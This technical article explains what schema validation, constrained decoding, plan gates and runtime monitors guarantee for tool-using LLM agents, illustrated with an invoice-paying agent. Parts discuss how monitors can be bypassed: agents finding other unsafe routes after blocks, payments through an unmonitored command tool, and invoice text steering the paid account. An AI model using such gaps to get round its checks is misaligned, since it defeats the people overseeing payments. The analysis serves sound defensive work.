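# Schema-validated plans and deterministic tool-call sequences in LLM agents: what they guarantee and what they do not

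## Tool calls, plans, and what a guarantee can be about

A large language model (LLM) generates text. An LLM agent is a program that uses this text to select actions. The model outputs a request to run a named function with given arguments, and ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. Each request is a tool call, and the available functions (a database query, a bank transfer, a command to a laboratory instrument) are the agent's tools. The same instruction can lead to different calls because the model's output can vary between runs.

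Developers commonly control an agent's tool calls in two ways. Some make the model write a structured plan and check that plan against a schema, a machine-readable description of permitted fields, types and values, before any tool runs. Others require that the same request always produce the same sequence of calls. Both controls guarantee something, but less than the words "validated" and "deterministic" suggest. How much they guarantee depends on whether the guarantee covers a single call, a plan, one run of the agent, or a comparison of many runs.

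### The loop and the plan

Most agents run in a loop. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a prose description and a schema for its arguments. The model receives this list and the user's instruction, then outputs either a tool call or a final answer. If it outputs a call, a separate program called the runtime parses the call, runs the function and appends the result to the conversation. The model then receives the longer conversation, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. Because every effect passes through the runtime, ordinary code can check a proposed call and refuse to run it.

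Consider an agent in a company's accounts department. It has four tools: `read_invoice` fetches an invoice, `lookup_supplier` fetches a supplier's bank account and contact from the company's own register, `pay` transfers money, and `send_receipt` notifies the supplier. A clerk types "pay invoice 1043". A good run leaves this record:

```
1  read_invoice     invoice_id=1043
                    → supplier_id=S-77, amount=418.00, currency=EUR
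2  lookup_supplier  supplier_id=S-77
                    → account=A-5521, contact=C-12
3  pay              invoice_id=1043, account=A-5521, amount=418.00, currency=EUR
                    → payment_id=P-9
4  send_receipt     to=C-12, payment_id=P-9
                    → status=sent
```

Such a record is a trace, an ordered list of (tool, arguments, result) triples. The agent determines the tool and arguments, and the result comes from the outside world. This distinction matters when comparing two runs.

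In the step-by-step loop the model chooses step 3 only after it has read the results of steps 1 and 2. This makes the agent flexible. If the invoice turns out to carry the mark "already paid", the model can stop. But nobody can inspect the whole course of action in advance, and whatever text the supplier put on the invoice is in front of the model when it picks the account to pay. The alternative is to have the model write a plan before the first call:

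```json
[
  {"id": "s1", "tool": "read_invoice",
   "args": {"invoice_id": "1043"}},
  {"id": "s2", "tool": "lookup_supplier",
   "args": {"supplier_id": "$s1.supplier_id"}},
  {"id": "s3", "tool": "pay",
   "args": {"invoice_id": "1043", "account": "$s2.account",
            "amount": "$s1.amount", "currency": "$s1.currency"}},
  {"id": "s4", "tool": "send_receipt",
   "args": {"to": "$s2.contact", "payment_id": "$s3.payment_id"}}
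]
```

The entry `$s1.amount` stands for whatever amount step s1 returns. The plan has to use such references because it is written before anyone has read the invoice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking agent behaviour, defines a plan as a finite sequence of *grounded* actions, each tied to the state before it. In planning research, "grounded" normally means that every argument has a concrete value. Only the first step of the invoice plan meets that standard. A check on the plan can therefore establish where the amount will come from, but not what it will be.

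The usual language for schemas is JSON Schema, which describes JSON data and is itself written in JSON. One for the arguments of `pay` might read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
    "account":    {"type": "string"},
    "amount":     {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 5000},
    "currency":   {"enum": ["EUR", "USD"]}
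  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "account", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A validator checks whether one piece of data matches this schema. It rejects a call with a missing account, a negative amount, yen as the currency, or a field the schema does not define. But it accepts a payment of 4,180 euros for an invoice of 418, and it accepts any string as the account, including a fraudster's, so a schema-valid call can still be wrong. The validator compares the call only with the schema, not with the invoice, the earlier calls, or what the clerk intended. The same schema would reject step s3 of the plan, because `$s1.amount` is a string and the schema requires a number, so a plan needs its own schema that allows references.

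### Who wants such controls, and where a check can sit

Payment tools need checks that go well beyond types. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (Marron, 2026) specifies a transfer function in stages. The first version is a bare signature (an amount in dollars, a payer, and a payee), which Marron calls dangerous, citing incidents involving such interfaces with direct losses above $50 million. He then adds constant bounds (more than zero and at most 100 dollars), followed by a spending limit set by the user, an authorization token, and a list of the resources the function may touch. The last version permits a transfer above the limit if the log of earlier events contains the user's approval for the same payee and amount. JSON Schema can express the constant bounds but not the approval rule, which depends on what happened before the call. Marron notes that even the last version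 lets one approval cover two identical payments.

Compliance officers tend to want history-dependent rules like these. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an email and payments assistant under three policies: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list, never let the day's transfers to one recipient exceed a cap, and send nothing after the user has revoked access. A program can check the second policy with a counter and the third with a flag. The first depends on whether a text contains personal data, which Ray allows only a fallible judge to decide, so any guarantee for that policy is limited by the judge's accuracy.

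Scientists have a different reason, which is reproducibility. Workflow systems such as Nextflow and Snakemake already execute a fixed graph of processing steps reproducibly. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) puts an agent in front of such a system and uses the model only to turn the scientist's question into a structured intent, from which ordinary code generates the workflow. For agents that run scientific computations, *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) separates structural validity (the data conform to the declared schemas), procedural verifiability (someone can check the route taken against an executable protocol) and scientific validity (the evidence answers the research question). Schema validation secures structural validity and traces support procedural verifiability, but establishing scientific validity still takes knowledge of the field. In the accounts department,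 the counterpart to scientific validity is whether the company owes the money.

A check can sit at five places, and it sees something different at each.

| Where the check sits | What it can see | A rule it can apply to invoice 1043 |
|---|---|---|
| During decoding, while the model writes the call | The text of one call so far | `amount` must be a number; the decoder excludes anything else |
| At the call | One complete call | The amount lies between 0 and 5,000 |
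| On the whole plan, before any tool runs (a plan gate) | All intended calls, no results | A supplier lookup comes before the payment and a receipt after it |
| During the run (a runtime monitor) | The proposed call and the trace so far | The account is the one that `lookup_supplier` returned |
| Across runs | Several traces | The same request leads to the same calls |

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tests monitors for rules that span several steps, reports that most defences shipped with agents today apply to a single call or prompt. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring was the most mature form of enforcement in their corpus, but that its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short horizons.

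### Safety and liveness

Rules about a run come in two basic kinds, and computer science has had exact definitions of both since the 1980s. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that terminates simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P contains a point of no return:

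> If σ ∉ P, then there is some i such that, for every continuation β, σ[..i]β ∉ P.

Here σ[..i] is the first i states of σ. "The agent pays only accounts that `lookup_supplier` has returned" is a safety property of the invoice agent. If a run reads the invoice and then pays the account printed on it, the second call violates the property, and no later lookup can undo the violation. "The agent never pays the same invoice twice" is also a safety property.

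A liveness property stipulates that a good thing eventually happens. What defines it is that no beginning is ever hopeless:

> For every finite beginning α there is some continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a receipt" is of this kind. Alpern and Schneider call the pattern *leads-to*. After step 3 of the invoice run, the rule has not failed, because the receipt may still come, and no later step can be identified as the moment the run goes wrong.

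An agent's run eventually ends, and once the runtime has closed it, an auditor can read the trace and report that a receipt is missing. Dantas and colleagues accordingly interpret their rules over finite traces. The distinction still matters during the run, because at the last moment when anyone could have stopped the payment, no rule had yet been broken.

Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. For the requirement "the run makes exactly these four calls in this order", the safety part is that no call ever departs from the list, so an agent that does nothing satisfies it. The liveness part is that the fourth call eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. When someone claims that an agent "follows its approved plan", it is worth asking which part the mechanism guarantees.

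### What a monitor that can only stop a run enforces

A runtime monitor reads each proposed call, compares it with the rules and the trace so far, and blocks violations. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a mechanism of this general type can enforce, if all it can do is watch a system's steps and terminate the system before a violation. His answer is that every such policy is a safety property. The argument needs only what the monitor lacks:

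- It sees one execution, so it has to judge each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- It cannot see the future. If the run so far would count as a violation were it to end here, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the later step may never come.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it.

Put together, these conditions amount to the definition of safety.

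Schneider describes the monitor as an automaton that changes state as the run proceeds and halts the run when no transition fits. The lookup rule needs only two states if we ignore which account is involved. The automaton starts in "not looked up", where it allows every call except `pay`. A completed `lookup_supplier` call moves it to "looked up", where it allows every call. To compare accounts too, it must store the value the lookup returned.

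His example of this limit also involves payment. Once a customer has paid, a policy can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. The seller can stop, and no finite run can be rejected for lacking a delivery that might still come later. Similarly, a monitor can block every call the invoice agent tries to make after `pay` except `send_receipt`. The supplier still gets no receipt if the email server is down or the model ends its turn without making that call.

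Adding a deadline turns the liveness rule into a safety rule. "A receipt goes out within 60 seconds of payment" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment. However, Schneider shows that a monitor cannot enforce rules of this form, because halting the agent does not stop time from passing. If the deadline is measured in calls instead of seconds ("within two further calls"), a monitor can enforce it, because a halted agent makes no further calls. But a run can comply with this rule without being useful, since the supplier gets no receipt if the monitor halts the agent before it sends one.

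Ray extends this result to tool-using agents, whose actions carry data and often cannot be undone. His gate must be sound (no violation ever takes effect) and transparent (it never alters a run that complies). If the gate gets reliable answers to questions such as "is this recipient approved?", it can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property whose violations it can recognize with its limited memory. Ray gives "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm" as an example of a policy the gate cannot enforce. Nobody can retract the payment once it has gone out, and blocking it as a precaution would alter a compliant run in which the confirmation would have followed.

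In theory, a more powerful monitor called an edit automaton can hold actions back and release them later, so it could buffer `pay` until the confirmation arrives. This fails for invoice 1043 because `send_receipt` needs the payment number, which only a completed `pay` returns.

A plan gate falls somewhat outside this theory because the plan gives it some information about later steps. Schneider excludes mechanisms with such information from his class and leaves open how much power it adds. A gate on the invoice plan can refuse a plan that has no receipt in it, whereas a stop-only monitor can never refuse a run for lacking one. The gate then guarantees that the plan contains the step, but whether the run reaches it is still a liveness question.

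A mechanism can block most unsafe actions without enabling agents to finish their tasks safely. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues report a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark of transactional tasks, in which a mechanism blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures may not generalize, since they come from one study and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their survey's main claims as very low. The direction of the result is consistent with what theory suggests for a mechanism that can only block actions.

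An agent's reaction to a blocked call also complicates the testing of monitors. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* runs its monitors over recorded traces, including 36,700 runs from the security benchmark AgentDojo and 483 attack chains from another, STAC. This tests every monitor on the same behaviour, with no noise from the model, but a recorded agent cannot react to a block. Ray shows that when blocking changes what the agent proposes next, traces from runs without a gate do not necessarily show the trade-off between safety and usefulness in runs with one.

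All of this assumes that the monitor sees every action, that it can stop the agent, and that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor's state. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which holds only if the rule's author has identified every way to send a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the invoice agent also has a general tool for running commands, and the bank accepts instructions from the command line, a rule about `pay` covers only one of the two ways to make a payment. Marron's design protects the history by letting only the runtime write to the event log, from the actual results of calls, so an agent cannot satisfy the approval rule by inventing an approval.

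### Properties of several runs

A monitor that looks at only one run cannot check some requirements. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls these requirements hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented as a set of traces. One of the paper's examples is a service agreement that requires the mean response time over all runs to be under one second. This is not a trace property, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be under one second would be a trace property. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes requirements on information flow, knowledge and robustness among those that nobody can judge from individual executions.

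An important requirement of this type for the invoice agent is that the free text on an invoice should have no influence on which account receives the money. Even if a run pays the right account, its trace is not enough to determine whether the text had any influence, because that depends on what the agent would have done with different text on the same invoice. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent such influence actually enforce a stricter rule on single runs, one that implies the absence of influence. Here the stricter rule could be that the account must come straight from `lookup_supplier`, with a lookup that does not itself depend on the free text. This rule can be checked, but it also forbids the legitimate case in which a clerk enters a corrected account by hand.

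The first version of *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008) defines a form of determinism in which, if two runs agree on their first j − 1 visible events, their j-th events must either both be inputs, whose values may differ, or be the same output. The paper was concerned with secrecy, so "visible" meant visible to a user without clearance. For an agent, we can count everything in the trace as visible, with tool calls as outputs and tool results as inputs. Two runs then violate determinism if they share the request and every call and result up to some point, but their next calls differ. If a supplier changed banks overnight and `lookup_supplier` returns a new account, the two `pay` calls will differ without violating determinism. The 2009 version instead compares whole runs that begin in indistinguishable states. Under that definition, the changed account would count as a difference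 unless the supplier register is part of the starting state. People who say that an agent is or is not reproducible should say which comparison they mean.

Showing a violation of determinism takes two traces, but a finite part of each is enough. Clarkson and Schneider generalize safety to such pairs of traces and call it 2-safety. They imagine an outside observer who can reset the system at any time and who, at any point, has seen only a finite number of finite, possibly incomplete runs. If two runs diverge after the same history, the system is not deterministic, and no further runs can change that. If all the runs match, the agent may be deterministic, or it may diverge on the next attempt.

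Matching reruns (new runs from the same input) can be useful evidence that an agent doesn't often depart from its usual sequence of tool calls, but no finite number of them rules out a departure. Suppose an agent departs from that sequence in 1% of reruns, independently each time. The probability that 100 reruns all match is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a tester needs 299 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one departure. These figures apply only to a single request in an unchanged environment.

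A monitor can replace some of the missing runs with constructed ones. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) lets a monitor compare an observed run with one it constructs at runtime, using a function supplied by whoever writes the specification. For invoice 1043, this function could compute the four calls that a correct program would make from the same tool results. The monitor would then catch the first run that departs from those calls, but it would still give no information about runs that have not taken place.

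A proof that a system is deterministic has to come from how the system is built. Clarkson and Schneider show that a property that a pair of traces can refute, such as determinism, can be restated as an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side, and proved by standard methods. The proof requires a description of everything the system can do. This is easy to get for a short program that calls four tools in a fixed order, but for a language model behind a provider's interface the user has only the outputs. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* relies on the system's construction when it promises that identical intents produce identical workflows, because the workflow generator is ordinary deterministic code. The promise doesn't cover the earlier step from question to intent. If the model derives different intents from the same question on two days, the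 scientist gets two different workflows, each reproducible from its own intent.

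## Enforcing a schema on a single tool call

The inference engine (the program that runs the model) can enforce the schema of a call such as `pay` by excluding tokens that would break it as the model writes. Alternatively, the server that runs the tool can reject a finished call that doesn't conform. Either way, every call that reaches the bank is schema-valid. When a call would have broken the schema, the first method produces a different, valid call, while the second produces an error message.

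### Masking tokens during decoding

A model writes a call token by token, where a token is a short piece of text such as `418` or `EUR`. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the engine picks one. Constrained decoding puts a filter between these two operations:

1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar that describes every conforming text. A finite automaton is enough for a flat list of fields. Objects that can nest to any depth need a context-free grammar, because the engine has to remember how many brackets are still open.
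2. At each step, the engine works out which tokens may come next. A token may come next only if some conforming text begins with everything written so far plus that token.
3. The engine sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the mask. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. The engine draws a token from the rescaled probabilities, moves the automaton forward and returns to step 2, until the grammar permits the call to end.

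Suppose the model has written `"currency": "` in a call to `pay`, whose schema permits only EUR and USD. The mask leaves `EUR`, `USD` and fragments of them such as `US`, and removes `GBP` and `euro`. Numeric limits work the same way, digit by digit. If the maximum is 5,000, the model may write `0` after `418`, but after `4180` the mask blocks any further digit until the model writes a decimal point.

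Computing a mask for every token takes time, though less than engineers used to expect. In Verma's (2026) *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, a JSON constraint slowed two 8-billion-parameter models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on a current version of the vLLM engine. Verma had predicted that it would at least halve throughput.

### What the mask does to the probabilities

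Take a step at which the model gives a forbidden token a probability of 0.5 and two allowed tokens 0.3 and 0.2. The mask removes the first, and rescaling divides the others by the 0.5 that remains:

> 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6  and  0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

The choice between the two allowed tokens is still random. Two independent runs pick the same token with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, up from 0.38 before masking, so the mask makes runs somewhat more alike in this case.

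Masking can also make runs less alike. If a supplier bills in pounds, the model might give `GBP` 0.98, `EUR` 0.012 and `USD` 0.008. After masking, the two permitted currencies again have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the probability that two runs agree falls from 0.96 to 0.52. The agent picks at random between two wrong currencies. The finished call contains no record that the mask removed 98% of the probability here but only half of it in the first example. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, because the engine then always picks the most likely remaining token, but here that token is `EUR`, which is still wrong.

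A mask also doesn't give the distribution one would get by keeping only the model's valid outputs. Suppose the schema for `account` lists the two accounts that a supplier has registered, A-5521 and B-7710. The model starts with `A` or `B` with equal probability. After `A` it completes the registered number only 10% of the time and otherwise gets the digits wrong, while after `B` it completes the registered number 90% of the time. Both openings can still lead to a valid account, so the mask leaves them at 0.5 each and later forces the correct digits. Conditioning on a valid output gives a different answer:

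> P(A | valid) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The model writes account A-5521 in 5% of its unconstrained calls and in 10% of the valid ones. Masking raises the account's share to 50% of all calls.

In general, let p(x) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the complete call x, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, given the text so far. Then

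> masking: p(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)
> conditioning: p(x) / P(valid)

Masking favours calls that pass through a point where the mask removed most of the probability, which is where the model was least likely to continue validly. If the model never writes an invalid call, every Zₜ equals 1 and both formulas give the original distribution.

A developer can sample from the conditional distribution without a mask by letting the model write freely, discarding invalid calls and retrying from the same input. The same method works for whole plans. In the account example, half of all attempts fail, so a valid call takes two attempts on average, and a limit of three attempts leaves a 12.5% chance of getting no valid call. If the developer adds the error message to the next attempt, the input changes and these figures no longer apply.

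### Rejecting the finished call at the tool boundary

Boundary validation works with any model, because it needs only the text of the call. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a server for electron microscopes, built for agents running on local models. It offers 30 tools, each with a schema written in Pydantic, a Python library for declaring and checking data. The agent sends a call as JSON, and the server tries to build the corresponding Pydantic object. This step checks types, units and ranges and rejects any field the schema does not define. The server contacts the microscope's own software only if this step succeeds. Otherwise it returns an error that names the field and the limit.

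The limits include a stage tilt between −80° and +80° and an exposure between 0.001 and 60 seconds. As a test, dos Reis and Dravid told the agent to tilt the stage to 95°. The agent issued a call with that value, and the server rejected it without sending a command. The agent then reported the rejection and proposed a tilt within the range.

A mask with the same limit could have led to a worse outcome. After the digit `9`, it blocks `5` because 95 is out of range, but it lets the number end at 9. The result could be a valid call for a 9-degree tilt that nobody asked for, with no error to alert the operator. Similarly, if the schema capped payments at 1,000 euros and the agent had to pay a genuine invoice of 4,180, a mask would block the last digit and could leave a payment of 418. If the tool description states the limit, the model may avoid this by choosing another course, but the mask doesn't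 make it do so. A check on the finished call is therefore better for limits whose violation a human should hear about.

dos Reis and Dravid call the property they obtain "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". Their schema does not replace hardware interlocks, models of beam damage, an operator's approval or the facility's own rules. A 60-second exposure is within the limits, and whether the sample survives it depends on the sample. The evidence for the system is also narrow. All tests ran against a simulator, and dos Reis and Dravid declare a patent interest. The 120 tests that involve no language model all passed. Of 15 tests with a live model, between 12 and 15 passed depending on the run, and the recurring failures came from a model that changed the order of steps, which no check on a single call can detect.

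Some validators modify a call instead of rejecting it. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETO, an orchestration system tested on a large collection of simulated web services. RETO's "schema gate" checks required fields, types and enumerated values, and silently drops unknown top-level fields. If a call still fails, RETO first tries simple mechanical edits, then asks a language model to repair the arguments, up to a fixed number of repairs per run. It validates each repaired call again. In the paper's experiments, removing the repair step lowered the share of tasks solved.

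The same leniency is risky for a payment tool. If the model adds `"dry_run": true` to simulate a payment but `pay` has no such field, a strict validator rejects the call, while one that drops the field lets a real payment through. Repair can also let a wrong call through. After an error saying that 41,800 exceeds the maximum, the model may shorten the amount to 4,180, which passes the second check but is still wrong.

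### What strict modes promise

The large providers now offer constrained decoding as a setting. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's guide for developers, promises responses that always adhere to the schema the developer supplies, whether the response is a function call or a message. An older option called JSON mode guarantees only that the text parses as JSON. The guide also sets out several exceptions and limits:

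- The model may refuse a request for safety reasons. The refusal then arrives in a separate field and need not follow the schema.
- The response may hit the token limit and break off before the JSON is complete.
- Only part of JSON Schema is available. Every field must be required (a developer can imitate an optional field by permitting `null`), objects may not have extra fields, and nesting stops at ten levels. An unsupported schema produces an error.
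- Fine-tuned models support fewer features still, and lack numeric ranges and text patterns.
- The values "can still contain mistakes". If the input has nothing to do with the schema, the model may invent content to fill it.

The schema for `pay` fits within this subset, including its range from 0 to 5,000. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model what to return when the input doesn't fit the schema. For the invoice in pounds, the developer could add `OTHER` to the list of currencies, so that the mask allows a truthful answer.

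Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that compiles each tool's schema into a grammar that constrains the model's output. The setting guarantees that the named tool exists and that the arguments match its schema, so a booking system that expects the number 2 never receives the text "two". Anthropic says developers therefore do not need to validate and retry calls. However, its ready-made toolsets for operating a computer or a browser do not accept the setting, so an agent that uses them to pay invoices through a bank's website gets no such guarantee.

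A grammar may also not cover every constraint in a schema. The documentation for *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a third-party client library for Claude on docs.rs, lists minimum, maximum and length limits as unsupported in Claude's strict mode. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's service, but it would explain why one of Anthropic's examples lists each permitted number of passengers from 1 to 10 instead of giving a range. A developer who relies on the 5,000-euro limit should also check it in the tool's server, even if the provider guarantees that types will be correct.

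Even with a mask, a call can be truncated. In the terms of the previous section, the mask enforces a safety property, because the text never leaves the grammar, but completing the call is a liveness property. In August 2024, when OpenAI's feature was new, the developer Simon Willison passed on a warning that a model can keep producing valid output without closing the object until it reaches the token limit. This can happen in the `account` field of `pay`, which is an unrestricted string. A runtime that parses the call before running it will at least detect the missing closing bracket.

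### Valid calls and correct calls

Verma used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard to test how much a schema improves the calls themselves. This benchmark compares a model's tool call with the expected function and arguments without running the call. Each model answered with and without a schema constraint, on 40 tasks per category with five random seeds. A separate category contained requests that no available tool could handle, so the right response was to make no call.

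| Model | Valid format, without → with schema | Correct call, without → with schema | Made no call when none was suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |

For the two models whose format was already valid, the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 points, as the masking formula predicts, because the mask had nothing to remove. Almost half of their calls were valid but wrong. Qwen3-8B gained 15.5 points in format and 5.5 in accuracy. Verma thinks accuracy probably rose because some calls had been right in substance though malformed, but did not publish the item-by-item results that would settle it. The last column covers unnecessary calls, which a schema on arguments cannot prevent because they can be perfectly valid. All three models are small and by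 now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current ones, but the distinction between the columns doesn't depend on model size.

The 0.0 does not prove that constrained decoding is harmless. In another experiment, Verma gave models 200 grade-school mathematics problems and compared free answers, answers requested in JSON, and answers forced into JSON by a mask. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9%, 80.5% and 55.2%, so enforcement lowered its score by 25.3 points beyond the effect of the request. Qwen3-8B's score fell by only 1.2 points, and gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 in a noisier measurement. A mask can lower a score only if it removes tokens that the model would otherwise have used, and the experiment does not show which tokens those were. The problems also did not involve tools. But the same Llama model lost nothing on one task and 25.3 points on another, which is a good reason to measure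 accuracy with and without enforcement on the task at hand before turning on a strict mode.

A schema can also serve as documentation. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a pilot in which an agent diagnosed faults in a simulated software system. The agent read prose descriptions of its tools in one condition and JSON Schemas containing the same information in a second. In a third, it read the schemas and also received a detailed error report after each invalid call. The pilot used a single very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on eight tasks with limits of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps, for a total of 276 scored runs.

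The average number of invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 with prose to 3.72 with schemas, while the average number of valid calls that did not fit any acceptable solution to the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Part of this rise is mechanical, since only a valid call can count as this kind of error. If the study's categories do not overlap, these two kinds of error, plus failing calls, came to 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, so the schemas mostly changed the type of error. The detailed error reports made no difference to either average. The agent solved no task in any condition, so the pilot cannot show whether schemas help an agent succeed. A model that could solve some of the tasks might well make better use of the steps it saves.

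### Equivalent schemas with different results

Developers usually choose how to divide actions into tools for engineering reasons. An accounts agent could have one tool for everything, or a separate payment tool for each currency:

```
native   pay(invoice_id, account, amount, currency)
merged   accounts(action="pay", invoice_id, account, amount, currency)
split    pay_eur(invoice_id, account, amount)
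         pay_usd(invoice_id, account, amount)
```

All three designs permit the same payments. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested whether models behave the same way with such designs. They rewrote the tools of a synthetic environment into as many as 32 equivalent schemas and ran eleven models on the same 2,748 tasks. A program translated every valid call back into the original action, so only the interface varied. When a call broke the current schema, the agent received an error and could correct the call.

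Merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 points across nine open models, while splitting tools did little harm. When the merged tool also nested its arguments inside an object, all nine models lost between 19 and 73 points. Newer models were more robust, but two closed models from 2026 still varied by 32 points depending on which of the equivalent schemas they received. Liu and colleagues found that the same designs lowered success when they rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks.

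Many failures with the merged tool occurred because smaller models kept calling the old tool names, received errors and got stuck. Constrained decoding can help by forcing the model to name a tool that exists, but it does not teach the model how to use the interface. On Qwen3-4B, a mask that forced the first call to use a tool in the schema raised success with the merged tool from 36% to 65%. One sentence in the prompt explaining the calling convention did almost as well, at 64%. In another design, where the agent had to ask for a tool's argument names before using it, the mask raised success only from 7% to 9%, while the one-sentence instruction raised it to 52%. The mask lowered success by 11 points in a design that spread each action over several calls, and made no difference on the original tools.

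These results complicate the advice to make schemas as strict as possible. Restructuring tools to express a tighter rule can also raise or lower how often the model gets the call right, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues found that testing on about a hundred tasks from the intended use ranked candidate schemas nearly as well as testing on the full set.

### A valid payment of the wrong amount

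Either method of enforcement lets through the schema-valid overpayment of invoice 1043, 4,180 euros instead of 418:

```json
{"invoice_id": "1043", "account": "A-5521", "amount": 4180.00, "currency": "EUR"}
```

Tighter schemas catch some wrong amounts, as a comparison with a second mistake, 481 euros, shows.

| Rule for `amount` | 4,180 instead of 418 | 481 instead of 418 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
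| At most 5,000 (the current rule) | Accepts | Accepts | |
| At most 1,000 | Rejects | Accepts | Blocks genuine invoices above 1,000 |
| A whole number of cents | Accepts | Accepts | Catches only fractions of a cent |
| One of the supplier's list prices: 209, 418 or 836 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts 836, and suits only suppliers with fixed prices |
| Exactly 418 | Rejects | Rejects | Needs a new schema for every invoice |

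A range limits the size of the loss. An enumeration works better when the permitted values are few and known in advance, as with currencies and sometimes prices, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen value is the right one for the invoice. Similarly, an enumerated list of supplier accounts prevents payment to an unlisted account but still allows payment to the wrong supplier.

Only the last rule catches every wrong amount, and to write it the runtime must already have read the correct amount from the result of `read_invoice`. The model then has nothing left to decide, so it would be simpler to remove `amount` from the arguments and let `pay` fetch the figure from the invoice record. Otherwise a runtime monitor has to compare the amount with the invoice. Even the strictest of these schemas can't detect an error in the invoice itself, so if the supplier billed 418 euros for goods worth 148,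 it would enforce a payment of 418 euros.

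## Validating a whole plan before any tool runs

Some faults can't be found by checking each call separately. A receipt step may refer to a payment that the plan never makes, or two steps may each wait for the other. Validating the whole plan can catch these faults before the agent has paid or sent anything. In *SPIN*, Ozaki and Patel (2026) built such a check for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. They did so because a misnumbered step or a wrong agent name could crash a run, leaving no way to tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or only the plan format.

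### The gate as an algorithm

1. The model receives the request, the descriptions of the tools and the required format, and writes a plan.
2. A validator, which is ordinary code, checks the plan and returns a list of errors.
3. If the list is empty, the gate hands the plan to the executor, the program that runs the steps.
4. If there are errors and attempts remain, the model receives the errors, writes a new plan, and the process returns to step 2.
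5. If no attempts remain, the run halts without having called a tool.

A limit of T retries gives the model at most T + 1 attempts. Ozaki and Patel's validator tries to collect every error instead of stopping at the first, so a plan with several errors needs fewer model calls.

Plan formats differ in how much a validator can check. In SPIN, each step consists of a task in ordinary language, the agent responsible for it, the earlier steps it depends on, and the expected output. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (Liang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has a small model plan early-stage drug discovery as a JSON list, in which each step names one of 18 tools, its arguments and its position. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a graph in which an arrow from one step to another means that the second must wait for the first, but the paper includes no implementation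 or measurements. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) uses a similar graph but lets it grow while the agent is running.

### Structural checks

To check an invoice plan, a validator needs the list of registered tools and a schema for each tool's arguments. If it also has schemas for the results, it can check references to individual fields.

| Check | A fault it catches in an invoice plan | Validators that use it |
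|---|---|---|
| Every tool or agent name is registered | The plan calls `find_supplier`, which does not exist | Ozaki and Patel; Liang and colleagues |
| Arguments match the tool's schema | `pay` has no `account` | Liang and colleagues |
| Steps refer only to earlier steps | The receipt cites a payment in step 5 of a four-step plan | Ozaki and Patel |
| There are no cycles | The lookup waits for the payment, which waits for the lookup | Wei |
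| Every step is reachable | A second lookup leads nowhere | Wei, in a weaker form |
| Joins are consistent | A step waits for "any one" of a single alternative | Wei |

If steps may refer only to lower-numbered steps, cycles are impossible, because following references always leads to a lower number. Wei's graphs have no such numbering, so the validator has to sort the steps. It repeatedly removes a step that depends on no remaining step. If steps remain but none can be removed, they contain a cycle.

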